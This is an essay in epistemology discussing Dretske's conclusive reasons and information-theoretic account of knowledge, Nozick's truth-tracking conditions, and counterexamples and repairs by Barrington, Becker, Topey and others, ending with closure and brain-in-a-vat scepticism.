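Even when a state's content is clear, the state can be true without being knowledge. Suppose somebody releases our northern bacterium in southern water, and a nearby bar magnet happens to pull it downwards. The bacterium's own magnet is doing what its ancestors' magnets did, and it points towards safe water. But it would have pointed that way even if there had been no safe water there. A state can also have a function without being right very often. Millikan's example is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail to warn of danger. Most of these slaps may be false alarms, but a slap still means danger, because the few true alarms were enough to keep beavers slapping. If most are false, a young beaver that dives at a slap when there happens to be a wolf on the bank has been warned truly, but by a signal that is usually false.

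## Dretske on reasons and signals that rule out the alternative

The bacterium beside the bar magnet pointed to safe water only by luck. In his 1971 paper "Conclusive Reasons", well before his work on functions, Dretske had published a condition that excludes this kind of luck. The paper is about the reasons people have when they know something.

### The thermometer that sticks

Dretske's definition runs:

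R is a conclusive reason for *p* if R would not be the case unless *p* were the case.

R is whatever a belief rests on, for example that a thermometer reads 98. The reading does not logically guarantee the temperature, since thermometers can break. The definition requires only that this thermometer, as it actually is, would not have given this reading if the temperature had been different.

According to *Fred Dretske*, a page on the Information Philosopher website, one of the paper's examples is a thermometer that sticks at readings above 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit, normal body temperature. Suppose that its mercury moves freely up to that mark but sometimes catches above it. A mother takes her son's temperature and correctly reads 98. If his temperature had been anything else, the mercury would have stopped somewhere else, so she has a conclusive reason for believing that it is 98. The next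 day the thermometer correctly reads 100. But the mercury might also have caught at 100 if his temperature had been 102, so the reading is not a conclusive reason for believing that it is 100. It is still a conclusive reason for believing that he has a fever, provided somebody has shaken the mercury down since the last fever, because the mercury never climbs past 98.6 without a fever.

So the important question is whether this reading would have been different if this belief had been false. It doesn't matter much whether the thermometer is generally reliable.

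Having a conclusive reason takes a little more than there being one. Adams, Barker and Clarke (2017), in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, quote Dretske's full conditions. The mother must believe *p* without doubt and on the basis of R, and she must either know R or have R as an experience. Dretske thought that these conditions, with minor additions, were both necessary and sufficient for knowing *p*. Using the word "know" in the conditions doesn't make them circular, because she knows that the thermometer reads 98 from the way it looks to her, which is an experience and requires no further knowledge.

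None of these conditions requires her to be able to defend her belief. She may never have heard that the thermometer sticks, and she may have no answer if a neighbour calls it useless. Dretske allowed that she might even have forgotten R, or be unable to put it into words. The reason is conclusive because of a link between the reading and the temperature, which holds whether or not she has thought about it. The drawback is that she cannot tell the two days apart. She is equally confident on both, but she knows her son's temperature only on the first.

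The condition explains why someone who holds one lottery ticket in a million does not know that she will lose. She believes it because the odds are so poor, but the odds would be exactly the same if she were going to win, so they are not a conclusive reason. In a passage from 2005 that Adams and colleagues quote, Dretske says the same about relying on somebody who might lie. He adds that this requirement, rather than a wish to refute sceptics, led him to deny closure, the principle that competent deduction from what we know always gives us more knowledge.

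Dretske's condition is too weak, though, to be sufficient for knowledge. Suppose again that the thermostat shows "low" if the room is below 18 degrees or its battery is flat, and that the battery is flat a tenth of the time. Today the room is cold and the battery is good. A guest who has never thought about batteries sees "low" and concludes that the room is cold. In the nearest worlds where the room is warm, the battery is still good, so the display would have shown "normal". The guest therefore has a conclusive reason by the definition. But he would have drawn the same conclusion in a warm room on any day when the battery was flat, so it seems too generous to say that he knows. In *Subjunctivism and Subjunctivitis* (1994), Robert Fogelin used a counterexample of Martin's to make the general point that the conditional can be true even when the reason is not conclusive.

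### From reasons to signals

Ten years later, in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske replaced the conditional with a probability. He restates the definition in a summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983):

A signal carries the information that *s* is F if the probability that *s* is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given only what the receiver already knows.

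The thermostat's signal does not meet this requirement. If the room is cold half the time, independently of the battery, the probability that it is cold given a reading of "low" is 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.91. As on the state-based definition, the reading carries only the information that the room is cold or the battery is flat.

The clause about what the receiver already knows allows one signal to inform two people differently. If somebody tells you that your opponent's knight is not on a certain square, and you can see that his other pieces left it only one other square, you learn where the knight is, while someone who cannot see the board learns only where it isn't. The probabilities must also rest on laws rather than coincidence. When a thermometer in my room reads 72 degrees and your room is also at 72, the reading carries information about my room but not yours, because it would have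 been 72 whatever the temperature in your room.

For Dretske, knowledge is belief that information causes or sustains, so a signal can carry information without knowing anything. Suppose you and a friend have agreed that he will knock three times, pause, and knock three times more. If that pattern makes you believe that he has come, you know that he has. If any knock would have convinced you, you do not know it, even though he knocked as agreed, because the pattern is the feature that carried the information, and it played no part in convincing you.

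The believer does not have to be reliable in other ways. A gullible man will believe you if you tell him that there are three elephants in your back yard, but when he looks over the fence and sees them, he knows that they are there. The signal has to exclude the alternatives. His belief does not exclude them, since he might have believed it just because you told him.

### Why 0.99 will not do

Dretske defended the strict requirement of probability 1 partly by considering chains of communication. He accepted what he called the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a perfect copy of a perfect copy is as good as the original.

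Suppose instead that 0.99 were enough. A harbour sends word inland about whether a ship has docked, which is as likely as not. Each station along the road copies "yes" or "no" from the station before and gets it right 99 times in 100. By the 0.99 standard, every station has the information about what the previous station wrote, so by the xerox principle the last one has the information about the ship. But the second station is right only if both copies were right or both were wrong, which has a probability of

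0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802,

already below the standard. After *n* stations the probability is (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2, which for a hundred stations is about 0.57, little better than a coin toss. No station has failed to pass the information on, and yet it has not arrived. A standard of 0.999 would only lengthen the road. If the probability is 1 at every step, it is still 1 at the end.

Dretske had a similar argument about combining facts. If a probability of 0.9 were enough for a signal to carry information, a signal could carry the information that *s* is F and the information that *s* is G, each with a probability of 0.91, but fail to carry the information that *s* is both, because the probability of both could be below 0.9.

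The philosopher Patrick Suppes replied in *Probability and information* that in the real world we should expect information to decay along a chain, and that we often do become more sceptical of a conclusion as it depends on more pieces of evidence. That seems a fair reply to both arguments. Few people would say that the hundredth person to hear a rumour knows what the first one knew, so someone who prefers a lower standard can give up the xerox principle.

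The same reply is harder to give to Dretske's remaining argument, which involves no copying. A bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, and somebody draws one at random without showing it to you. You cannot know that the ball is red just from knowing what was in the bag. You still couldn't know it if the bag held one white ball and 99 red ones, or one white and 999,999 red, which is the lottery again. Anyone who sets the probability required for knowledge below 1 must either say that you do know once enough of the balls are red, or find something other than the probability to explain why you don't.

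### The speedometer and the daffodils

If a gauge can carry information with probability 1, it meets all of Dretske's requirements for a signal. He held that it still knows nothing because it has no beliefs, and his explanation starts with two ways of coding a fact.

In *Sensation and Perception*, an extract from his book, Dretske (1981) distinguishes two ways a signal can carry the information that *s* is F. It carries the information in *digital* form if it carries no more specific information about *s*, and in *analog* form if it does. This is not the usual distinction between discrete and continuous signals. If I tell you that there is coffee in the cup, my statement carries that information in digital form, because you learn nothing else about the cup. A photograph carries it in analog form, because it cannot show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much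 there is and what shape the cup is.

Dretske's example of turning one form into the other is a device for learner drivers. A speedometer registers any whole speed from 0 to 99 miles an hour and feeds a converter that sounds one of four tones, so that the driver knows when to change gear. The lowest tone covers speeds up to 14, the next 15 to 24, the third 25 to 49 and the highest 50 and up. At 43 miles an hour, the pointer shows one of a hundred possible speeds, which is about 6.6 bits of information if all are equally likely. The third tone only narrows the hundred to twenty-five, which is 2 bits. The converter discards most of the information and sounds the same tone for 43 and 32, which the speedometer registers as different speeds. Dretske thought that all recognition requires this kind of loss, so a program that has a different response for every size and slant of the letter A has not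 yet recognised an A.

The converter classifies speeds, but Dretske still does not credit it with a belief, because it cannot learn. The speedometer gives it all the information it would need to sound a tone only between 30 and 35 miles an hour, but nothing that happens to it will ever lead it to do so. Dretske contrasts it with a child who has not yet learned what daffodils are. She may have better eyesight than her teacher and so get more information from the flowers, but unlike her teacher, she does not know that they are daffodils, because she has not learned to extract that fact from what she sees.

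Learning also explains how a belief can be false, as it does in Dretske's later account of the jay. According to Dretske, when a child learns what a bird is, some structure in her brain acquires the role of responding to the information that a thing is a bird. If seeing an aeroplane later activates the same structure, that structure represents the aeroplane as a bird.

This gives Dretske a better reason than Russell's for refusing to say that the calculating machine knows its sums. But this reason applies to the converter because of how it is built, and would not apply to a machine that changed its own responses with training.

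### What may stay fixed, and when learning stops

The obvious objection is that hardly any real signal gives what it indicates a probability of 1. The spring in a voltmeter might weaken, the resistance of its leads might change, or someone might have tampered with the dial. If these possibilities count, the needle carries no information about the voltage, and we know next to nothing.

Dretske replies that nobody can measure how well a signal follows its source without treating some lasting circumstances as fixed. He calls these *channel conditions*. An engineer who calls a line noiseless has assumed that nobody will cut it. Similarly, we can correctly call a refrigerator empty even though it contains air. If the voltmeter's spring is in fact sound and stable, we set the probability that it will fail at 0, and the needle's reading can then give the voltage a probability of 1.

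But we may not set the probability of every unlikely possibility to 0 in this way. Jimmy has a twin brother, Johnny, who rarely comes home so early in the afternoon. Dretske says that when you see Jimmy come through the door, you do not know that it is Jimmy, because it could have been Johnny. So whether we may ignore an alternative cannot depend only on how improbable it is, since a voltmeter's spring may be more likely to fail this afternoon than Johnny is to come home early.

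Stability explains some of the difference, since Johnny comes and goes while springs mostly stay as they are, but it does not settle the thermostat case. If the owner put in a new battery yesterday, we could treat the battery as a channel condition, as an engineer testing the sensor would, or as one of the things that vary. A reading of "low" carries the information that the room is cold if the battery is a channel condition, but not otherwise. Dretske admits that there is something arbitrary or pragmatic in such choices, and replies that the same is true of our ordinary notion of knowledge. He is probably right, but this makes the requirement of probability 1 less strict than it looked. Someone content with 0.99 could often get to 1 by treating whatever accounts for the remaining hundredth as a channel condition.

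Jerry Fodor, who doubted that selection could settle what the frog's eye is for, made a different objection about learning in the 1980s. Suppose a child's lessons about birds end on Friday, and on Saturday she calls a distant aeroplane a bird. Dretske says she is mistaken because her lessons gave a structure in her head the role of responding to birds. Fodor replies that nothing happens on Friday night to separate learning from use. If her teacher had pointed to the same aeroplane on Thursday, she would have called it a bird then too. So even during the lessons the structure carried only the information that something was a bird or a distant aeroplane, which would make her right on Saturday.

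The lack of a sharp line is not a serious problem, since there is no sharp line between childhood and adulthood either. A defender of Dretske can also say that Thursday was a lesson because the teacher would have corrected her. That answer has some merit, but it relies on the teacher's aim or the purpose of the corrections, and no longer on what information the structure carried.

Dretske's discussion of water makes the problem harder for him. Every sample from which a child learns the word also contains oxygen atoms, so he has to explain why her concept is not that of things containing oxygen. He answers that she will not call rust or air water, though they contain oxygen too. But if we test the other child in the same way with an aeroplane, she calls it a bird, so by this test her concept is that of a bird-or-aeroplane and, again, she has made no mistake. Dretske appealed to function in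 1988 partly to avoid this difficulty. The difficulty doesn't affect his account of what a signal must do for a belief to be knowledge, but it leaves the content of the belief unsettled.

### Omar's shoes

*Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge* (Becker 2025) applies the 1971 definition to a new problem, knowing that one's own belief is not false. Omar, a decent and straightforward man, is wearing shiny white shoes and tells you that they are new. You know that he has new shoes, and surely you can sometimes also know that this belief is not false. But if it were false, you would still hold it and still think that it was not false. The sensitivity condition requires that you would not believe something if it were false, so it implies that nobody can ever know that their own belief is not false.

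The same condition lets you know that you have a *true* belief about the shoes, which is odd, because that is the stronger claim. (If you had no true belief that they were new, either you would not believe it or they would be old, and if they were old you would not believe it.) Some philosophers try to save the condition by considering only beliefs that you would have formed in the same way. As Becker explains, this helps only when you would have formed a false belief about the shoes in a different way. Melchior ruled out other ways by replacing Omar with Robinson Crusoe, whose only companion on the island has to rely entirely on Crusoe's word.

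Becker goes back to reasons, and asks whether the reason *would be the case* if the belief were false, and not whether you would still *have* it, in the sense of believing it and relying on it. In the simplest version, your reason for thinking that your belief is not false is that Omar has new shoes. If the belief were false, he would not have new shoes, so the reason would not be the case. You would still think that it was, but this no longer matters. That removes the contradiction between sensitivity and knowing that one's belief is not false. It also makes such knowledge very cheap, and Becker expects many readers to want something better than "because what I believe is true". They can have a longer chain:

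- Your belief is not false, because Omar is not lying or mistaken. If it were false, he would be lying or mistaken.
- He is not lying or mistaken, because he is trustworthy. If he were lying or mistaken, he would not be trustworthy.
- He is trustworthy, because in your experience he tells the truth. If he were not trustworthy, you would not have had that experience.

Each reason depends on the thing it supports. Yet your experience does not depend on whether your belief is true, since you would have had the same experience of Omar if he had slipped just this once. This is possible because counterfactual conditionals cannot always be chained together. Becker cites Stalnaker's example of J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It does not follow that he would have been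 a traitor if he had been born a Russian.

The middle link is the doubtful one. Becker needs Omar to be untrustworthy in the nearest worlds where he is lying or mistaken, but trustworthy in the nearest worlds where you falsely believe him, and grants that some will find this contentious. The smallest change that makes Omar's statement false is surely a single lie or slip, and you would still believe him, since you are standing in front of him and inclined to do so. The nearest worlds of both kinds therefore seem to be the same, and he cannot be both trustworthy and untrustworthy in them. Making him untrustworthy would also mean changing his character and his past. Becker suggests that it may be more natural to compare how normal the worlds are than how near, since a trustworthy man does not normally say false things about his own shoes.

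Even with that change, the chain fails in the same way as the relay stations did under the 0.99 standard. Every link holds, but the experience at one end still does not rule out a false belief at the other. For information, such a failure is incompatible with the xerox principle, so anyone convinced by that argument in 1981 should reject the longer chain.

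## Nozick on belief that follows the fact

In 1981, the year of Dretske's book on information, the American philosopher Robert Nozick published an account of knowledge that resembles Dretske's earlier one but applies the counterfactual conditional to the belief itself, not to the reason for it. It appeared in his book *Philosophical Explanations*, and later in abridged form as *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988). According to Nozick, a person S knows that *p* if and only if four conditions hold:

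| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | *p* is true | *p* |
| (2) | S believes that *p* | S believes *p* |
| (3) | If *p* were not true, S would not believe that *p* | not-*p* → not-(S believes *p*) |
| (4) | If *p* were true, S would believe that *p* | *p* → S believes *p* |

The arrow stands for "if … were so, … would be so". Condition (3) is the sensitivity condition, and condition (4) is the adherence condition. Becker and Black write in *The resilience of sensitivity* that Nozick used "sensitivity" for both conditions together and called the third "variation", but later writers used "sensitivity" for the third alone. A belief that meets both conditions *tracks* the truth.

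Nozick reads condition (4) as covering nearby situations, other than the actual one, in which *p* is true. It therefore adds something to (1) and (2), which require only that *p* is true and that S believes it. On Lewis's rule (4) would be redundant, because no world is nearer to the actual world than the actual world itself. Nozick gives the example of an emitted photon that goes to the left. It doesn't follow that it would go to the left if it were emitted, because it might just as well have gone to the right.

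Condition (1) excludes false beliefs, and (2) excludes a speedometer, which carries information but has no beliefs. Condition (3) excludes the farmer who relies on the rusted weather-cock, and (4) excludes anyone who relies on the spinning one.

Nozick tests the conditions on a Gettier case. Two other people are in his office, and he has excellent evidence that a particular one of them owns a Ford, so he concludes that somebody in the office owns one. In fact that man no longer has a Ford, but the other, a stranger, does. The conclusion is true and Nozick believes it, so (1) and (2) hold. Condition (4) also holds, as long as he didn't get his evidence by a fluke, because in nearby situations where somebody in the office owns a Ford he would have the same evidence and draw the same conclusion. But if nobody there had owned a Ford, the stranger would have had no car or been elsewhere, and the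 evidence about the first man would have been just as good. Nozick would still have believed that somebody owned one, so (3) fails.

The same goes for Russell's man who looks at a stopped clock just when it is right. Suppose the clock stopped at twenty past three and it is now twenty past three, as he believes. He would also have believed this if he had looked at that moment in slightly different circumstances, perhaps from nearer the door. But if he had looked five minutes later, he would still have believed that it was twenty past three.

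### The man in the tank

In both cases only (3) fails, so neither shows that (4) is needed. Dretske's 1971 account contains nothing like (4), as Nozick himself remarked. Nozick adds it to handle the case of a man floating in a tank while operators stimulate his brain. They make him believe that he is floating in a tank and that they are stimulating his brain. His belief is true, but it isn't knowledge. Condition (3) holds, because if he were not in the tank he would not believe that he was. The fact he believes also helps cause his belief, which is one of Nozick's reasons for not simply requiring that the fact cause the belief. But the operators could have given him a different belief, or none. In those nearby situations he is in the tank and doesn't believe it, so (4) fails.

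This explanation depends on the operators being capricious. If they had a firm rule of telling every captive where he was, the man would believe he was in the tank in nearly every nearby situation in which he was there, and (4) would hold. That seems about right, since he would then be rather like someone with a truthful informant.

Nozick also uses (4) to explain a case of Gilbert Harman's. Somebody kills a country's dictator, and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Later all the newspapers falsely deny it, and everyone who reads the denials either believes them or doesn't know what to think. One man happens to miss them and goes on believing the truth. We hesitate to say that he knows, and Nozick's explanation is that he would have lost his belief if he had read the denials.

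Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires adherence. Steven Luper, whose argument Becker and Black summarise, holds that a method can give knowledge even if it produces false negatives. Suppose a blood test is never positive for a healthy person but randomly misses half of those who are ill. A patient who tests positive surely knows she is ill. Yet she could easily have been ill and tested negative, so her belief fails (4). This objection seems good to me, but anyone who drops (4) because of it needs another explanation of what is wrong with the belief of the man in the tank.

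### The grandmother

The four conditions give the wrong result for a grandmother whose grandson visits her. She sees him walking about and believes that he is well, or at least able to walk. If he had not been, the family would have told her that he was fine, to spare her the worry, and she would have believed them. Her belief therefore fails (3), even though she can see that he is walking.

Nozick's answer is to hold her method fixed. We should ask what she would have believed if the boy had been unable to walk and she had still *seen* him. Clarke, Adams and Barker (2017), in *Methods Matter*, set out the amended conditions, which in slightly simpler words are these. S knows *p* by method M if:

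(1) *p* is true;
(2) S believes *p* by M;
(3) if *p* were false and S used M to settle whether *p*, S would not come to believe *p* by M;
(4) if *p* were true and S used M to settle whether *p*, S would come to believe *p* by M.

With this amendment, the grandmother counts as knowing, and (4) becomes more reasonable. If you glance up from the washing-up and see a fox in the garden, you know that it is there, although you would have missed it if you had kept looking at the plates.

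Under the amendment, though, the man in Harman's case meets (4) after all if his method was reading the first edition, because he would have believed the report whenever the dictator was dead and he read that edition. To keep the original verdict, we have to say his method was following the news, which would normally have included the denials.

People often believe something by more than one method. In *Philosophical Explanations* a father believes that his son is innocent of a crime, partly out of faith in him and partly because he has just seen it proved in court. The proof meets the conditions but the faith doesn't, since he would have kept his faith even if his son were guilty. For Nozick, a person knows *p* if he believes it by some method that meets the conditions and that outweighs any method of his that doesn't. One method outweighs another if he would follow it when the two disagreed.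 If the father would have believed his son innocent whatever the court heard, his faith outweighs the proof and he doesn't know that his son is innocent. This is rather hard on the father, who may have followed the proof as carefully as a juror who does know, and differ from her only in what he would have believed without it.

### Russell's two clauses and Nozick's two conditions

Russell's clause (a) required different responses to relevantly different stimuli, and Nozick's condition (3) similarly requires that the belief be absent when the fact is absent. Clause (b) required the same response when nothing relevant differs, and condition (4) requires the belief to survive small changes that leave the fact as it is. Both ask whether the response would vary with the fact and with nothing else. For Russell, the instrument's purpose determines which differences are relevant, while for Nozick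 the method and the nearness of possible situations determine this.

Russell's clauses mention stimuli, whereas Nozick's conditions mention only the fact and the belief. On Nozick's account, someone can therefore know the date of Easter by reading a calendar, even though the stimulus is the print rather than the date. Conditions (3) and (4) do not require the date to cause the belief.

Nozick's conditions also refer to a belief *that p*, whereas Russell's test referred only to a response. So the man who believes exactly what a well-informed person disbelieves, and who passed Russell's test of accuracy, fails Nozick's condition (1), because all his beliefs are false. But we can say this only because we have already decided what he believes. Suppose he is in a certain state whenever the ice is too thin, and only then. If that state is the belief that the ice will bear him, he knows nothing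 about the ice, but if it is the belief that the ice is too thin, he meets all four conditions. The conditions don't determine which belief it is. Russell turned to purpose for an answer, and Millikan and Dretske to function, but Nozick takes the content of the belief as given and asks only whether the belief is knowledge.

Inversion can cause trouble even when the content is settled. John Williams and Neil Sinhababu describe a person who naps every afternoon between four and five and tells the time on waking by a clock that has always been reliable. Unknown to him, a cult designed the clock to run backwards during that hour today. At four its hands jump to five and then move steadily back, so at *t* minutes past four it shows 60 − *t* minutes past, which is correct only when *t* is 30. He wakes at exactly half past four, looks at the clock and believes it is half past four.

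He surely doesn't know that it is half past four. Yet if it had been 4:31, the clock would have shown 4:29 and he would not have believed that it was half past, so he meets condition (3). If he had looked at half past four from another part of the room, he would still have believed it, so he seems to meet condition (4). The clock is like Russell's inverted thermometer with a scale that happens to be right at one temperature.

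Clarke and colleagues reply that the clockmaker wanted to deceive people, so he might instead have made the clock run slowly all through the hour, in which case it could have shown 4:30 at some other time. They add that he might have made it switch off for a minute at half past, and then the sleeper would have formed no belief. These replies work only if such clocks belong to nearby situations, and Williams can stipulate that the cult's design is as fixed as he likes.

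Their more interesting reply is that a method must give true beliefs across a range of cases, and looking at this clock gives false ones for nearly the whole hour. The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on Nozick (1998) likewise classes his theory as a form of reliabilism, on which knowledge is roughly true belief from a reliable mechanism. Williams objects that (3) concerns the belief and not the method. In *Still Stuck on the Backward Clock* (2017) he takes (3) to require, roughly, that someone would not have *that* belief if it were false. He seems to be right about the wording, which allows the sleeper to form some other false belief instead. Requiring reliability across the whole hour is a sensible repair, but it adds to the four conditions. It also resembles Russell's requirement that an appropriate response be of a general type that suits the purpose. Reading a backward clock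 is not a suitable way to tell the time, even if it gives the right answer once.

### How finely to describe a method

We could describe the grandmother's method as using her eyes, looking at her grandson, or looking at members of the family late on a Thursday morning. We would consider different possible situations under each description. In *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, Mitchell Barrington uses variations on her story to argue that no description of the method is adequate.

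Suppose her method is looking at the boy, who is racing round the garden. If he had been ill, he would have sat reading a book, and she would have thought him perfectly well and fond of reading. So her belief that he is well fails (3). We could narrow the method to watching him play outside, but if he had been ill he might have played lazily in the sandpit, and she would have thought him tired. If we narrow it to watching him race round the garden, we can consider only situations in which he does so, even when he is ill. She then could not tell whether he was ill, and (3) fails again. Barrington thinks she plainly knows throughout that he is well.

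He compares this with a problem about causes. I throw a stone and break a window, but if I had not thrown it, a bird would have flown into the window and broken it. My throw still caused the break. Lewis dealt with such cases by following a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. A tracking theorist could likewise link the boy's health to his racing about, and his racing about to the belief. But such a chain can fail in the same way as Becker's chain of reasons about Omar's shoes.

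Barrington says that Nozick offers no principled way of describing methods. This is a little unfair, since Nozick did propose a test. Becker and Black quote him as saying that methods are the same if they are the same "from the inside", that is, in experience. Seeing a boy walk is a different experience from hearing that he is well, so the test explains the original case. But if the *whole* experience must be the same, we get the last variation, in which the grandmother sees the boy racing about whether or not he is ill. So the test must allow some details of the experience to change, and it is unclear which. Becker and Black mention another tension. Nozick's account is externalist, yet he tells methods apart by how they seem to the person using them, while also allowing that she may not know what method she is using.

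Barrington has also changed the story. Nozick's grandmother believed that the boy was well *or at least able to walk*, and Barrington acknowledges in a note that his argument would fail if she believed only this. I think Dretske's account provides the better reply about the stronger belief. The grandmother's reason for thinking that the boy is well is that he is racing round the garden, and by Barrington's own description he would not be doing so if he were ill, at least in the first two variations. Her reason is therefore conclusive, and we need not decide how to describe her method. Adams and colleagues build their own tracking theory on reasons of this sort. Their theory has the opposite weakness of counting too many beliefs as knowledge, as it did with the guest who trusted the thermostat.

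### Frank and the tomato juice

In all, Barrington presents thirteen counterexamples. In some of them, somebody seems to know a thing without tracking it.

An official authorises a nuclear bomb that wipes out a whole country, and confirms afterwards that nothing is left. His friend Frank was there, so he believes that Frank is dead. The only way to survive, which nobody knew about, was to be standing on one's head at the moment of impact, covered in tin foil, with a mouth full of tomato juice, humming the birthday song. Frank was not doing this, and the official surely knows that Frank is dead. Cancelling the bomb would be a much bigger change than putting Frank on his head in tin foil, because it would save everybody in the country. So in the nearest situations where Frank is alive, the bomb has still fallen and the official still believes that Frank is dead, which means that (3) fails.

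A tracking theorist might reply that Frank catching a plane the day before would be an even smaller change. If the official would have heard about that, (3) holds after all. If he wouldn't have, it is less obvious that he knows Frank is dead. This is a fair reply to the story as it stands, but Barrington could change the story so that Frank is in a prison there with no way out, and the difficulty would return.

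In his other example, Barrington is as certain as he is of almost anything that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation when he was handed the hemlock. But if Socrates had been thinking about it, Barrington would still believe that he was not. Nozick could say that Barrington doesn't know that Socrates was not thinking about it, just as he says that none of us knows that we are not in a tank near another star. That verdict has some appeal for the tank, because the possibility is designed to be undetectable, but much less for Socrates. The problem arises because (3) always concerns what someone would believe in the nearest situations in which *p* is false, however remote these are.

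### Beliefs that track by mistake

Other cases suggest that tracking is not enough for knowledge. In one, the narrator has dinner with a doctor who used to be involved with the narrator's husband, and dislikes him enough to believe the opposite of whatever he says. The doctor is jealous too and says only what he knows to be false. He says that antibiotics treat influenza, so the narrator believes, correctly, that they don't. If they did, the doctor would have denied it or kept quiet, so the belief meets (3). It also meets (4) as long as his malice is steady. The narrator then tracks the fact by reversing the doctor's lies out of spite.

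Requiring a method that works across a range of cases does not help here, because contradicting this doctor works every time he lies. An externalist could accept that the narrator knows. Barrington discusses a similar case, in which a medical test is accurate though all the available evidence is against it, and concedes that followers of Nozick may not share his view that such evidence matters. But the narrator has no more reason to contradict this doctor than to contradict an honest one, so it is hard to call the result knowledge.

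In another story, two mistakes cancel out. A tourist in Australia thinks that sharks have hooked fins and dolphins have straight ones, which is the wrong way round. But the government has secretly cut the sharks' fins to look like dolphins', because tourists were afraid of sharks, and then cut the dolphins' fins to look like sharks' when environmentalists complained that sharks were disappearing. The tourist sees a hooked fin, believes it is a shark and hurries out of the water. He is right, and if it had been a dolphin, its fin would have been straight and he would not have been worried.

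A defender can use (4) here. If the government could easily have decided against the scheme, there are nearby situations in which the tourist sees a shark with an ordinary straight fin and takes it for a dolphin, so he fails to track the truth. This reply weakens the longer the scheme runs, because situations without it become more remote, but the tourist's mistake about fins does not become knowledge with time.

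Barrington also objects that a tracking belief can rest on a false one. A man who has never heard of Jack Smith passes him in the street, mistakes him for his brother John, and concludes that he has seen one of the Smiths. His belief tracks the fact, because he would not have held it if he had not seen a Smith. Adams and colleagues discuss Ted Warfield's view that people sometimes gain knowledge from a false premise. In Warfield's best-known example, a speaker counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his hundred handouts will be enough. There are actually 52, but he surely knows that he has enough. However, the handouts would have been enough for any number near 53, whereas the man who saw Jack is right only because the stranger he mistook for John happens to be a Smith too.

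In Barrington's last case, a man blames ghosts for a power cut. He is right, and unknown to him, aliens are preventing every other cause of power cuts at his house. His belief therefore tracks the truth, though he has no better evidence than anybody else who blames ghosts. Barrington concludes that no purely metaphysical relation between a fact and a belief, such as causation, can amount to knowledge, because knowledge also depends on the believer's evidence. A tracking theorist will reply that hidden facts often matter, as when a fresh battery makes a thermostat's reading trustworthy. But the guest who reads the thermostat has some reason to trust it, whereas the man has no reason to think ghosts caused the power cut.

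### Inherited responsiveness

In *Saving Sensitivity*, Brett Topey restates the condition and gives it a narrower role, which is to help explain when a belief is *true by more than accident*. Knowledge may also require justification, so the narrator at dinner can have such a belief and still lack knowledge.

The first version of Topey's condition has two parts. S's belief that *p* is true by more than accident if and only if either:

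(i) S would not believe *p* if *p* were false; or
(ii) S believes some *q* whose truth is enough to make *p* true, that belief is true, and not by accident, and S takes the grounds for believing *q* to be enough for believing *p* too.

The second part lets one belief inherit its responsiveness from another. A jury hears overwhelming evidence that the defendant is guilty, and believes that nobody framed him by planting it all. If somebody had, the jury would have heard the same evidence, so this belief fails (i). But the jury also believes that he is guilty, and it would not have believed that if he had been innocent in some more ordinary way. The jury takes its evidence of guilt to show that nobody framed him, so that belief inherits its responsiveness from the belief that he is guilty.

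Topey claims that a condition of this kind makes Nozick's appeal to methods unnecessary. The grandmother, for example, believes that her grandson is walking about in front of her. She would not believe this if he weren't, because the family would then have told her only that he was well. If he is walking about in front of her, he is able to walk, so by (ii) her belief that he can walk is not true merely by accident. We can reach this conclusion without deciding how finely to describe her method.

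The first version is still too weak. Suppose somebody correctly guesses the exact number of stars in the Milky Way, and combines this belief with the true belief that his left shoelace is untied. If the combined belief were false, it would most likely be because he had tied his shoelace, and then he would not hold it. So it meets (i), even though he does not know how many stars there are. Topey therefore strengthens (i) by dividing what a belief requires of the world into *ingredients*, and requiring for each ingredient that S would not hold the belief if that ingredient were false. The combined belief now fails, because he would still hold it if the number of stars were different.

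Topey argues that the strengthened condition has no counterexamples. It seems to help with Socrates. Barrington believes that the PlayStation did not exist in ancient Athens, and if it had, history would have been so different that he would presumably not believe this. Since nobody could have been thinking about the new PlayStation before it existed, his belief about Socrates inherits its responsiveness from that belief. The case of Frank is harder. The official's evidence is that the bomb destroyed the country with Frank in it, but because of the tomato juice, this does not strictly guarantee that Frank is dead. If nothing else the official believes can serve as *q*, he is right about Frank only by accident, which is hard to accept.

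The shark case raises the opposite problem, because the tourist's belief appears to meet even the strengthened condition but not to be knowledge. He would not have believed that he saw a shark if he had seen a dolphin or nothing at all. Adding justification doesn't help if he learned about fins from a respectable guidebook with a misprint. He would then have a justified belief that varied with the fact only because the government's cutting happened to cancel out the misprint.

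## Safety as a rival condition, and knowledge by deduction

Nozick's conditions contain nothing like Topey's clause about inheritance. On Nozick's account, a person can know one thing, correctly deduce a second from it, and still not know the second. He therefore rejects the principle of closure. The principle seems obvious because whatever follows from a truth must be true.

### Hands and vats

A sceptic asks a woman how she knows that she has hands. Her experience would be exactly the same if she were a handless brain in a vat, stimulated by scientists, so the sceptic says she doesn't know that she isn't one. But if she has hands, she is not a handless brain, and she can see that this follows. So if she knew that she had hands, she would also know that she was not a brain in a vat. The sceptic concludes that she doesn't know she has hands. The same argument applies to almost any belief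 about the world around her.

Nozick agrees with the sceptic that a person does not know that she is not a brain in a vat, but he holds that she can know that she has hands. If she had no hands, she would probably have lost them in an accident, and she would have noticed. Her belief that she has hands therefore meets the sensitivity condition. Her belief that she is not a brain in a vat fails it, because she would still believe this if she were one.

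One of the two conditionals can be true while the other is false, because they concern different situations. If you were born in Leeds, you were born on Earth. If you had not been born in Leeds, you would probably have been born somewhere like Bradford, but it is hard to say what you would now believe if you had not been born on Earth. When a belief claims less, the nearest situation in which it is false may be more different from the actual one.

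Nozick also thought that the sceptic relied on two incompatible ideas. To show that the woman doesn't know she is outside the vat, the sceptic points out that she would believe the same inside it, which assumes that knowledge requires a belief that varies with the fact. To conclude that she doesn't know she has hands, he relies on closure, but a belief can vary with one fact without varying with everything that follows from it. This is a good reply to a sceptic who argues that way. Another sceptic might say only that her experience is no evidence against the vat, without needing to mention what she would have believed.

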